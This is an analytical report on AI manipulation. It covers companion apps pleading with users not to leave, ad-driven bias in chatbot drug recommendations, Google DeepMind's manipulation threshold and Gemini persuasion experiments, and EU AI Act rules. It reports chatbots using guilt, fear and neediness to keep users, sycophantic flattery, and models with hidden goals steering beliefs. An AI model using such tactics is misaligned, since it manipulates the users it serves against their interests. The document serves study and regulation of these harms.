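A company can also gain directly from influencing its users. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases if people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user wants to leave.

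The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was chosen as a contrast. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, and the second most common was to hint that leaving would hurt the companion.

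De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.2 |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
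| A role-played grab at the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that the companion exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

The headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement evidently refers to the number of messages, since time spent rose about sixfold. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the additional messages in general, but enjoyment was not why participants stayed. About three quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

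Spending an extra minute or so with an unfamiliar chatbot is a small harm. This experiment cannot show whether the effect would be larger or smaller for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. Heavy users, however, give an app more chances to try to prolong a conversation. In data from three other chatbots, people said goodbye in 12–23% of conversations, but in more than half of the longest ones.

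The tactics can also drive customers away. In the study's last experiment, they made people more likely to say they would abandon the app or criticise it to others, and needy and coercive language had the strongest effect. Competition might therefore remove the crudest appeals but leave the tactic that kept people longest, which was hinting at one more thing to say.

### Emotional reliance

Companies have more influence over people who depend on their product. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Replika users reacted with something like grief when the app removed erotic role-play. Research in the same literature also found that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, so attachment to a chatbot is not by itself evidence of harm.

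Reliance also develops without a companion app. In the Claude.ai conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted the model before almost every action, or asked it whether to shower or eat first. Message limits distressed some of them. About a quarter of the people with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no functioning support from other people. Those with a strong attachment most often used the model as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner.

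These people may have relied on Claude because they were already isolated, and the study cannot separate cause from effect. But a company that charges for more messages, or shows more advertisements in longer conversations, profits from reliance whether or not it intended to create it. A regulator could limit how companies exploit that reliance, for example by requiring companion chatbots to let users end a conversation without pressing them to stay. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, according to a press release cited in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025).

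### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to people on its free and cheapest paid tiers, according to Mediafax's *Reclamele din ChatGPT au ajuns la un ritm de 1 miliard*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them. Google also places advertisements in its AI answers. Adthena, which sells ad tracking, counted about 175,100 of them in five US shopping categories between June and September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*.

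OpenAI says that it labels its advertisements, that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot read conversations. Sims reports in *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users* that, before the launch, OpenAI also ruled out showing advertisements to minors or in conversations about health or politics. A labelled advertisement below an answer is ordinary marketing. Advertising would become manipulation if the advertiser's interest shaped an answer that the user took for neutral advice.

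OpenAI could earn more from advertising if ChatGPT's answers steered users towards products, which gives it some incentive to allow this. Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* reports that the company's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of a conversation. Most campaigns use bidding based on clicks or results, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*, so OpenAI earns more when users respond. None of these reports contains evidence that OpenAI has allowed answers to steer users in this way.

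An experiment in *The Lancet Digital Health* shows that advertisements can change which drugs AI models recommend. Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clinical cases, either alone or directly after a clearly labelled drug advertisement. In 13 cases involving prescription drugs, the advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35.0% to 47.6%, according to Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026). The share rose by 35 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect.

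HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that the models mentioned the advertisement in only 30% of answers. The advertisements did not increase recommendations for drugs that lacked supporting evidence, so a doctor who read a single answer might find nothing wrong. The bias appears only when someone compares answers with and without the advertisement, a test the researchers recommend to developers.

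The researchers placed the advertisement in the text the model read. If ChatGPT writes its answers without seeing the advertisements, as OpenAI's promise implies, this bias should not arise. Outsiders would need access to the system to confirm that, so there is a reason to have independent auditors run the comparison.

### A case that fits two causes

The study of companion apps recorded what the apps wrote but not why, so it can't confirm that commercial incentives caused the manipulation, though they seem an obvious explanation. A company might have told its companion to keep users talking. It might also have rewarded the model for longer conversations during training, and the model could have learned without instruction that guilt keeps people from leaving. The manipulation would then come from misaligned training and still increase the company's income. On Character.ai, users create many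 of the characters, so a possessive reply could be what a character's creator wanted.

A reward for longer conversations trains the model towards the company's own aim, so sorting by aim does not show whether misalignment or commercial incentives caused the manipulation. What the company knew is more informative. If it was unaware of the behaviour, a better test before release might be enough. If it found the behaviour and kept it because people stayed longer, the cause has become commercial, however the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, even though the users in its trial had liked it. A company that saw the same ratings and left the model in place would have chosen to profit from the fault.

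The three causes are therefore more useful as a list of things to investigate than as separate categories. An investigator cannot distinguish them from conversations alone. For a companion app, the investigator would also need the instructions given to the model, the rewards used in training and the company's internal reports on how users behave after saying goodbye.

### What the frameworks cover

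Google DeepMind's framework treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, so its threshold concerns what a model could help a malicious person do. The company's propensity tests could still reveal a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. The framework has a separate area for models that act against their operators' intentions, but a model can flatter people for their approval without evading anyone's control.

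A threshold on misuse does not cover the company's own product design. If Google designed a chatbot to plead with users to stay, nobody would be misusing the model, and its ability to help an outside attacker would not change. The framework also would not apply to a companion app from another company that has made no such promise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation. Its research category on undermining safeguards covers the deception of overseers, which is one form of misalignment, but does not cover how ChatGPT makes money. OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements out of ChatGPT's answers is a separate product policy, which the company can change without revising the framework.

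The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a risk of the model itself, so it could in principle cover manipulation caused by misuse, misalignment or commercial incentives, but only where the risk is large-scale. Consumer law and the EU's ban on certain manipulative practices, which can apply to commercial design, seem better suited to addressing harm to individual customers than a test of what the most capable models could do if misused.

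## Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. By then, Google DeepMind had been testing for at least a year how well its models persuade people.

### From persuasion tests to a threshold

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) presented an early set of Google DeepMind's tests. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak et al., 2024), a report on one of the company's open models, described four persuasion tests on volunteers from an online platform and also gave results for the larger Gemini models.

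| Test | What the model tries to do | Result for Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Charm Offensive | Play an old friend catching up with the participant | 82% of participants felt a personal connection |
| Hidden Agenda | Pose as a learning aid while getting the participant to click a suspicious link or run unknown code | 36% clicked the link and 17% ran the code |
| Money Talks | Persuade the participant to give part of a £20 bonus to charity | No significant difference from asking without a conversation |
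| Web of Lies | Argue for the right or the wrong answer to a simple factual question | A shift of 20% towards right answers and 3% towards wrong ones |

The models were pleasant to talk to but poor at persuading people of falsehoods. Human persuaders in Web of Lies shifted people by 23% towards wrong answers, with a margin of error of 14 points, while no model managed more than 9%. In the later conspiracy experiments, by contrast, GPT-4o argued for false theories about as effectively as against them. The subject may explain part of the difference, because a short chat about whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first offers few chances to invent evidence.

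Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in May 2024, and version 2.0, published in February 2025, had no threshold for manipulation. Flynn and colleagues introduced one with version 3.0 and said it builds on the company's research into the mechanisms of manipulation, meaning the work by El-Sayed and colleagues.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, repeats the definition word for word. In both versions, Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory", describes research on severe manipulation risk as "nascent", and warns that the threshold may change substantially. In version 3.0, it also called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory. Version 3.1 moved those into the main structure, which leaves manipulation as the only area with the label.

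Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework exempted the misalignment thresholds from the criteria for acceptable risk, but not the manipulation threshold. Before releasing a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, the company must write a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

A model reaches the threshold if, while interacting with people, it can manipulate them well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in "identified high stakes contexts", "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". None of these phrases has a published number, and only some have a test.

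| Phrase | Nearest test |
|---|---|
| "systematically and substantially" | Experiments on people, which staff compare with an unpublished alert threshold |
| "beliefs and behavior" | Ratings before and after a conversation; petitions, donations and investments |
| "identified high stakes contexts" | Experiments on public policy, finance and health |
| "additional" | Comparison with people who read information cards instead |
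| "at severe scale" | None |

Google DeepMind doesn't define "systematically" or "substantially". Presumably "systematically" rules out a model that occasionally manipulates a gullible user, and "substantially" rules out one that shifts many people only slightly. OpenAI's old levels were also vague, but they at least specified a kind of human persuader that the model had to match.

The framework does not name the high-stakes contexts either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says only that staff focused on areas where internal experts thought severe harm was "least remote".

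The definition covers only changes that happen as people interact with the model. A propagandist who has Gemini write posts for fake accounts seems to fall outside it, since the readers never interact with Gemini. The misuse that fits best is a chatbot with hidden instructions, such as one that gives investment advice and steers clients towards a worthless fund. Most of the influence operations OpenAI has reported do not work this way.

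As in the weapons threshold, "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, so harm counts even if a rival's model could already cause it. Google DeepMind considers rivals only later, when it decides on safeguards and release.

The comparison with information cards only partly captures this baseline, because a world without generative AI still has salespeople, canvassers and fraudsters, who persuade better than cards do. A model could easily beat the cards and still add little to what human fraudsters already do. The comparison is a cautious test, because it will flag a model early, but it measures additional harm poorly.

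The last phrase is the hardest to apply. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a massacre with 10,000 victims from 1% to 1.5%. The additional expected harm is 0.5% of 10,000, or 50 deaths a year. The model may be over the threshold if "severe scale" describes the massacre, but if it describes the 50 expected deaths, the answer depends on a number that Google DeepMind has not published. The company's notion of harm is broader than OpenAI's. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro lists psychological harm and damage to democracy alongside physical and economic harm, so a stolen election could count as a harm in itself.

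### Security against theft

For each threshold, the framework recommends a level of security that developers should apply to a model's weights, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 recommends "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups through measures such as background checks and simulated attacks. The weapons and cyber thresholds have the same level, while the two thresholds for AI research have levels 3 and 4.

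Google DeepMind gives two reasons for not setting a higher security level. Harm from manipulation arrives more slowly than other severe harm, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The company does not think the risk justifies slowing innovation with stricter security.

Both reasons have some support, since the effects of persuasion usually fade and a quick rebuttal can reverse them. But slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody notices it, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights in the meantime. The framework does not specify which social defences it refers to. Journalists, fact-checkers and platform investigators can respond to a public campaign, but they see much less of a private conversation between one person and a chatbot, which is the situation the threshold covers.

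### No lower level for manipulation

Version 3.1 has no Tracked Capability Level, its lower grade of threshold, for manipulation or cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praises the new levels because they start assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes severe.

By the same reasoning, a model that could talk thousands of people out of their savings, but could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, would trigger none of the framework's requirements. Google's other safety policies may apply, and the company says it may add levels for more risks as its analysis of threats develops.

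### The study of 10,101 people

In March 2026 the company published the research behind its tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. The participants were 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Each participant first gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their answers in a given direction. In the "explicit steering" condition, Gemini was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions mentioned no tactics and prohibited deceiving people or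 making things up. Neither condition resembles ordinary use, in which nobody gives the model a hidden goal.

Afterwards participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it.

| Subject | Opinion or preference | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | For or against a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
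| Finance | Split of an imaginary $1,000 between a steady and a risky fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra $1 bonus |
| Health | Choice between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial pack |

The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end. Measuring real choices about small sums improves on most earlier studies, which relied on opinion ratings alone.

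For beliefs, the researchers counted the people who changed instead of averaging points. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal. It "strengthened" if the person already leaned that way and moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The researchers then compared odds, meaning the number of people who changed divided by the number who did not. In finance, 327 people flipped and 175 did not after talking to the model under explicit steering (65%, odds of 1.87). After reading the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not (35%, odds of 0.54). The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4.

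The table gives the odds ratio for explicit steering first, then for non-explicit steering. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the cards, and an asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
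| Commitment in principle | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed beliefs far more than actions. On public policy, 40% of people signed the petition after explicit steering, compared with 34% after the cards. In finance, 62% invested some of their bonus, compared with 52%. But those who invested chose how to split the money themselves, so some of the increase may have occurred because a long conversation about investing made people more confident, even if they ignored the model's advice.

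These figures measure persuasion of every kind. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been persuaded by a sound argument. The model also argued for either side at random, so persuading participants did not necessarily leave them worse off. The experiments therefore measure something broader and much milder than the threshold's concern, which is manipulative ability that leads to harm, partly because causing real harm would be unethical.

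### Whether manipulative tactics predict success

To measure propensity, the researchers had another model search Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. They did this only for public policy. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where Gemini had a goal but its instructions did not suggest manipulation. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common tactics.

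The exact percentages are uncertain because the judging model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary people on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

Using tactics more than three times as often produced no detectable gain. On public policy, the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

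These correlations do not show that appeals to guilt backfire, because a model may turn to guilt when someone is already resisting. The researchers did not adjust the correlations for the number of comparisons, and they corrected the first published figures because of an error in filtering the data.

In finance and health, the other two subjects, explicit steering sometimes worked better. It strengthened 49% of beliefs in finance, against 42% without the instruction, and flipped 55% of beliefs in health, against 41%. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so the finding that propensity does not predict efficacy is based on one subject. It is still a good reason not to substitute a count of manipulative phrases for an experiment on people.

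### Differences between subjects and countries

King reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people about health, but this result depends heavily on the cards used for comparison. Under explicit steering, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 59% of the relevant participants in health and 49% in finance. The health cards, which took the form of customer reviews, strengthened beliefs in 58% by themselves, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The large odds ratio in finance therefore reflects weak cards as well as a persuasive model.

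Gemini also flipped fewer beliefs in health than in finance, so the cards do not explain everything. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions. Their advice to test each high-stakes subject separately seems sound, but ranking the subjects requires baselines of similar strength.

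Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to commit themselves or their money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

However, these comparisons combine the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards, so they show only that people in different countries respond differently to the tasks as a whole. To learn whether Gemini manipulates Indians more or less effectively than Britons, the researchers would have to compare the model's advantage over the cards in each country. Testing in several countries would still be prudent, since nothing in the study suggests that one country can represent the others.

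### How Gemini 3 Pro scored

Two months after introducing the threshold, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The main evidence was an early experiment of the same design with 610 people in the UK. On most measures, those who talked to Gemini 3 Pro or its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their beliefs and behaviour more than those who saw cards. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results did not come near the alert threshold.

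Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not its instructions encouraged them. This did not affect Google DeepMind's judgment of whether the model had reached the threshold. The company relies mainly on how effective the manipulation is, because the threshold concerns misuse and a malicious user can ask the model to manipulate.

A verdict of "not reached" is plausible because the effects on behaviour are modest, but outsiders cannot check it because Google DeepMind did not say how large an effect would set off the alert. The company has also revised its alert threshold for weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off that alert under the previous framework. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set it off under the revised framework, which the company describes as better calibrated to real-world harm.

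The evidence was also narrow. The 610 participants lived in one country and were asked to sign petitions and make donations, as in the policy experiments. The larger study later found much bigger effects on beliefs about finance, and found that results in one subject do not predict those in another. By the company's later standard, the test behind the verdict was too limited. The finance results might still have stayed below the alert threshold, but nobody outside the company can tell.

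Independent testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and rarely got an overtly harmful answer. This measures the model's willingness to help, not how well it would persuade. However, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that newer GPT and Claude models had become less willing to help with such requests, while Gemini had become more willing.

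All of this concerns a model from November 2025. Google released a more advanced model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three months later, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), and the earlier verdict cannot be assumed to apply to it or its successors. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still linked to a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. For other models, it referred readers to model cards, which summarise the results. King writes that the next experiments will cover sound, images, video and models that act on their own, and that the company is looking for an ethical way to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs.

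## Manipulation in EU law: banned practices and systemic risk

Voluntary frameworks let developers decide whether to track manipulation as a danger, but companies that offer AI in the European Union have less choice. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses manipulation in two places. Article 5 bans certain manipulative and exploitative practices, regardless of the company's size or the model's capability. Other articles require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harmful manipulation under the Code of Practice of July 2025. Because these rules apply separately, a chatbot could fall under the ban even if its model had passed every systemic-risk test, and a developer could breach its duties before its model had manipulated anyone.

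### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system in a way that meets all of these conditions:

- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group, or has that objective.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
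- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. Legislators then broadened it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. Only the courts can give binding interpretations, but national authorities will probably follow the guidelines.

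Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* gives the Commission's examples of each technique. An image hidden inside another picture is subliminal if viewers do not consciously notice it but their brains may still process it. Background sounds or pictures are purposefully manipulative if they change users' behaviour by making them anxious. A chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative is deceptive. Like Rudinow's definition of manipulation, the list joins different kinds of influence without explaining what they have in common. Nagging is neither hidden nor false, so the ban would cover it only if it counted as purposefully manipulative.

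Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines contrast these practices with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. An honest chatbot is therefore legal however well it persuades. The Act's preamble also protects common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, if they comply with other laws.

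According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" in its text suggests otherwise. Freshfields describes the test as whether a technique is designed to control behaviour or "objectively" aims to. The Commission makes some allowance for incidental manipulation. This matters for models that learn to manipulate in training, like the simulated therapist that encouraged only its most susceptible users. Nobody designed that behaviour, but it systematically exploited a weakness. A company that discovered the behaviour and left it in place would find it hard to call it incidental.

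The conditions on distorted behaviour and impaired decisions closely follow the EU's 2005 consumer law, so authorities have some experience with them. They are still hard to prove, because an investigator has to show what people would have done otherwise. In Google DeepMind's finance experiment, about 10% of participants seem to have invested part of their bonus because of the conversation with the model, but nobody can tell which ones. Since the article covers groups as well as individuals, an experimental comparison like this might be enough to fine a company, though it would be less useful to an individual customer seeking compensation.

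### Significant harm and vulnerable people

The preamble describes significant harm as sufficiently important damage to physical health, mental health or financial interests, and adds that it can build up over time. This condition excludes much manipulation. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the stress and discomfort users may feel are not significant harm. By the same reasoning, the ban would probably not cover a chatbot that uses a false warning to frighten a patient into taking her pills. El-Sayed and colleagues would find process harm in both cases, but Article 5 does not prohibit manipulation solely because it damages autonomy.

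Political manipulation also fits the ban poorly. A voter whom a chatbot tricks into supporting another candidate has not obviously lost health or money. But Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that a practice that falls outside the ban may still count as "high-risk". High-risk systems are legal but subject to heavy duties, and they include systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. The Act's national security exceptions also apply to the banned practices (DLA Piper, 2025), so they could exempt a government that runs an influence operation solely for national security.

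Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a particular technique or an impaired decision. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that praises children for attempting increasingly dangerous challenges. The provision can apply even if the toy does not deceive the children or hide anything from them, because it exploits their age.

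The ban applies alongside duties to label deepfakes and to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Privacy World calls the ban much narrower in scope than these duties. A correctly labelled chatbot can still break the ban, because people who know they are talking to a machine can still be deceived by a false claim about their savings.

### How manipulation entered the Code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale persuasion and manipulation, along with disinformation, among the systemic risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that even passages it left unchanged might be revised later. By the third draft, in March 2025, the item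 had become "harmful manipulation" and was one of four risks that every signatory had to assess.

Politicians who had negotiated the Act protested against that draft in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible. They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary". They called this reinterpretation of the law dangerous and undemocratic, and gave foreign interference and election manipulation as examples of what could go wrong.

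The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, partly meets their objection. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the work, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list and wrote that it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Discrimination, concentration of power and false content appear only among the examples that developers draw on when looking for further risks. The part of the assessment that every signatory must complete therefore covers damage to democracy mainly under manipulation.

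Samwald and colleagues describe the risk as a model helping someone achieve "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across a large population or among a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. They are particularly concerned with multi-turn conversations and with influence that people do not notice or could not reasonably detect.

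Distorted beliefs are enough under this definition, whereas Article 5 requires distorted behaviour. The definition also names high-stakes decision-makers, so it covers the manipulation of an official, which a study of average opinion can easily miss. But it includes persuasion without limiting it to unfair persuasion. Only the word "distortion", which the Code does not define, separates a very effective public health campaign from the risk. The definition also emphasises personalised targeting more than the evidence supports, since personal data added very little to a model's persuasive effect in the largest study.

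### What a signatory has to do

A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to take the following steps for harmful manipulation before it puts a model on the EU market:

1. Write scenarios of how the risk could arise from the model.
2. Collect outside information, such as research and records of past incidents, and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art.
3. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is.
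4. Compare the model with risk tiers that the developer has set in advance, leaving a margin for error.
5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and assess it again.
6. Send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a report with the results and the reasons for going ahead.

After release, signatories must monitor the model in use and give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already passed. They must also report serious incidents. If a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to a person's death, the developer generally has ten days from learning of it to send an initial report. For serious harm to someone's health, including mental health, it has fifteen days.

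The fourth step is the hardest to apply to manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. For other systemic risks, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice does not allow this for the four specified risks, which include manipulation, so a signatory cannot exclude manipulation on the grounds that nobody knows how to measure it.

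The rule is less demanding than it sounds, because developers choose their own tiers and may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate". A developer could define a tier as covering models that move opinion five points further than professional campaigners do in a ten-minute conversation. A study with enough participants could test this. The developer would then have to justify its claim that models below the tier pose an acceptable risk. That is much harder, because a shift in opinion is weak evidence of the eventual harm.

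The Code also sets standards for evidence. Its examples of good practice include adequate sample sizes and statistical power, and signatories must report how a model's scores compare with human baselines where these apply. An experiment with 200 people per group would be too small to distinguish a model from a human persuader, so it would be weak support for a claim that the model persuades no better than people do.

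### The ban and the systemic-risk duties compared

| | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What triggers the rule | A practice that meets every condition | The model's capabilities, whether or not anyone has misused it |
| In force since | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
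| Fines possible since | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Harm | Significant harm to a person or group, actual or reasonably likely | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, rights or society |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

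Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the systemic-risk duties. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €700 million for a banned practice and up to €300 million for neglecting systemic risk. For small companies and start-ups that breach Article 5, the maximum is the lower amount, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000.

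### A companion app on a rented model

Suppose a start-up sells a companion app with 40,000 users. The app runs on a model rented from a large developer, and the start-up has instructed the model to plead with users who say goodbye.

Under Article 5, the start-up is responsible for the app. The app's pleas are probably a purposefully manipulative technique, because the start-up wrote the instruction in order to change what users do. They also change behaviour to some extent, since people in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues stayed longer after such replies. It is less clear whether the pleas impair an informed decision, because most of the people who wrote back repeated that they wanted to leave, and so evidently knew what they wanted.

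The case would most likely fail on harm, because an extra minute of chat does not cause significant harm. It would be stronger if the app kept a depressed user awake night after night or talked him into spending his savings on virtual gifts. If the user were fourteen, the authority could rely on Article 5(1)(b) without having to prove that the pleas impaired an informed decision. That provision does not list loneliness, the weakness that companion apps are best placed to exploit. It covers a lonely adult only if the loneliness is connected with age, disability or a social or economic situation such as extreme poverty.

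The start-up has no duties under the Code, which applies to the developer of the model. That developer had to assess manipulation before release, probably before the app existed. Its report has to explain its assumptions about how other companies will build the model into their products. A long conversation with an attached user is an obvious scenario to include. The developer also has to make it easier for those companies and their users to report serious incidents. If it learns that the model contributed to a user's suicide, the ten-day deadline applies.

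An app with 40,000 users hardly reaches a "large population". But if several hundred apps use the same model and give it similar instructions, they could together reach millions of people, and the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to effects that spread through the supply chain in this way. The model's developer could forbid such instructions in its terms of use and cut off apps that violate those terms.

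So the app's ordinary pleas may be lawful under both sets of rules. General consumer law is the better tool against them, because it does not require significant harm and the Commission reads it as covering a customer's decision to keep using a service. An authority enforcing any of these laws will need the app's instructions and conversation records, because the conversations are private and users often will not realise there is anything to report.

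### Signatories and enforcement

The Code is not legally binding. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes it as a way for developers to demonstrate compliance until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. A developer that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must show by other means that it meets them. Even for a developer that signs, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

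Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. According to the Commission's page, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It therefore did not commit to treating harmful manipulation as a specified risk, although the Act still requires it to assess systemic risks if its models are capable enough.

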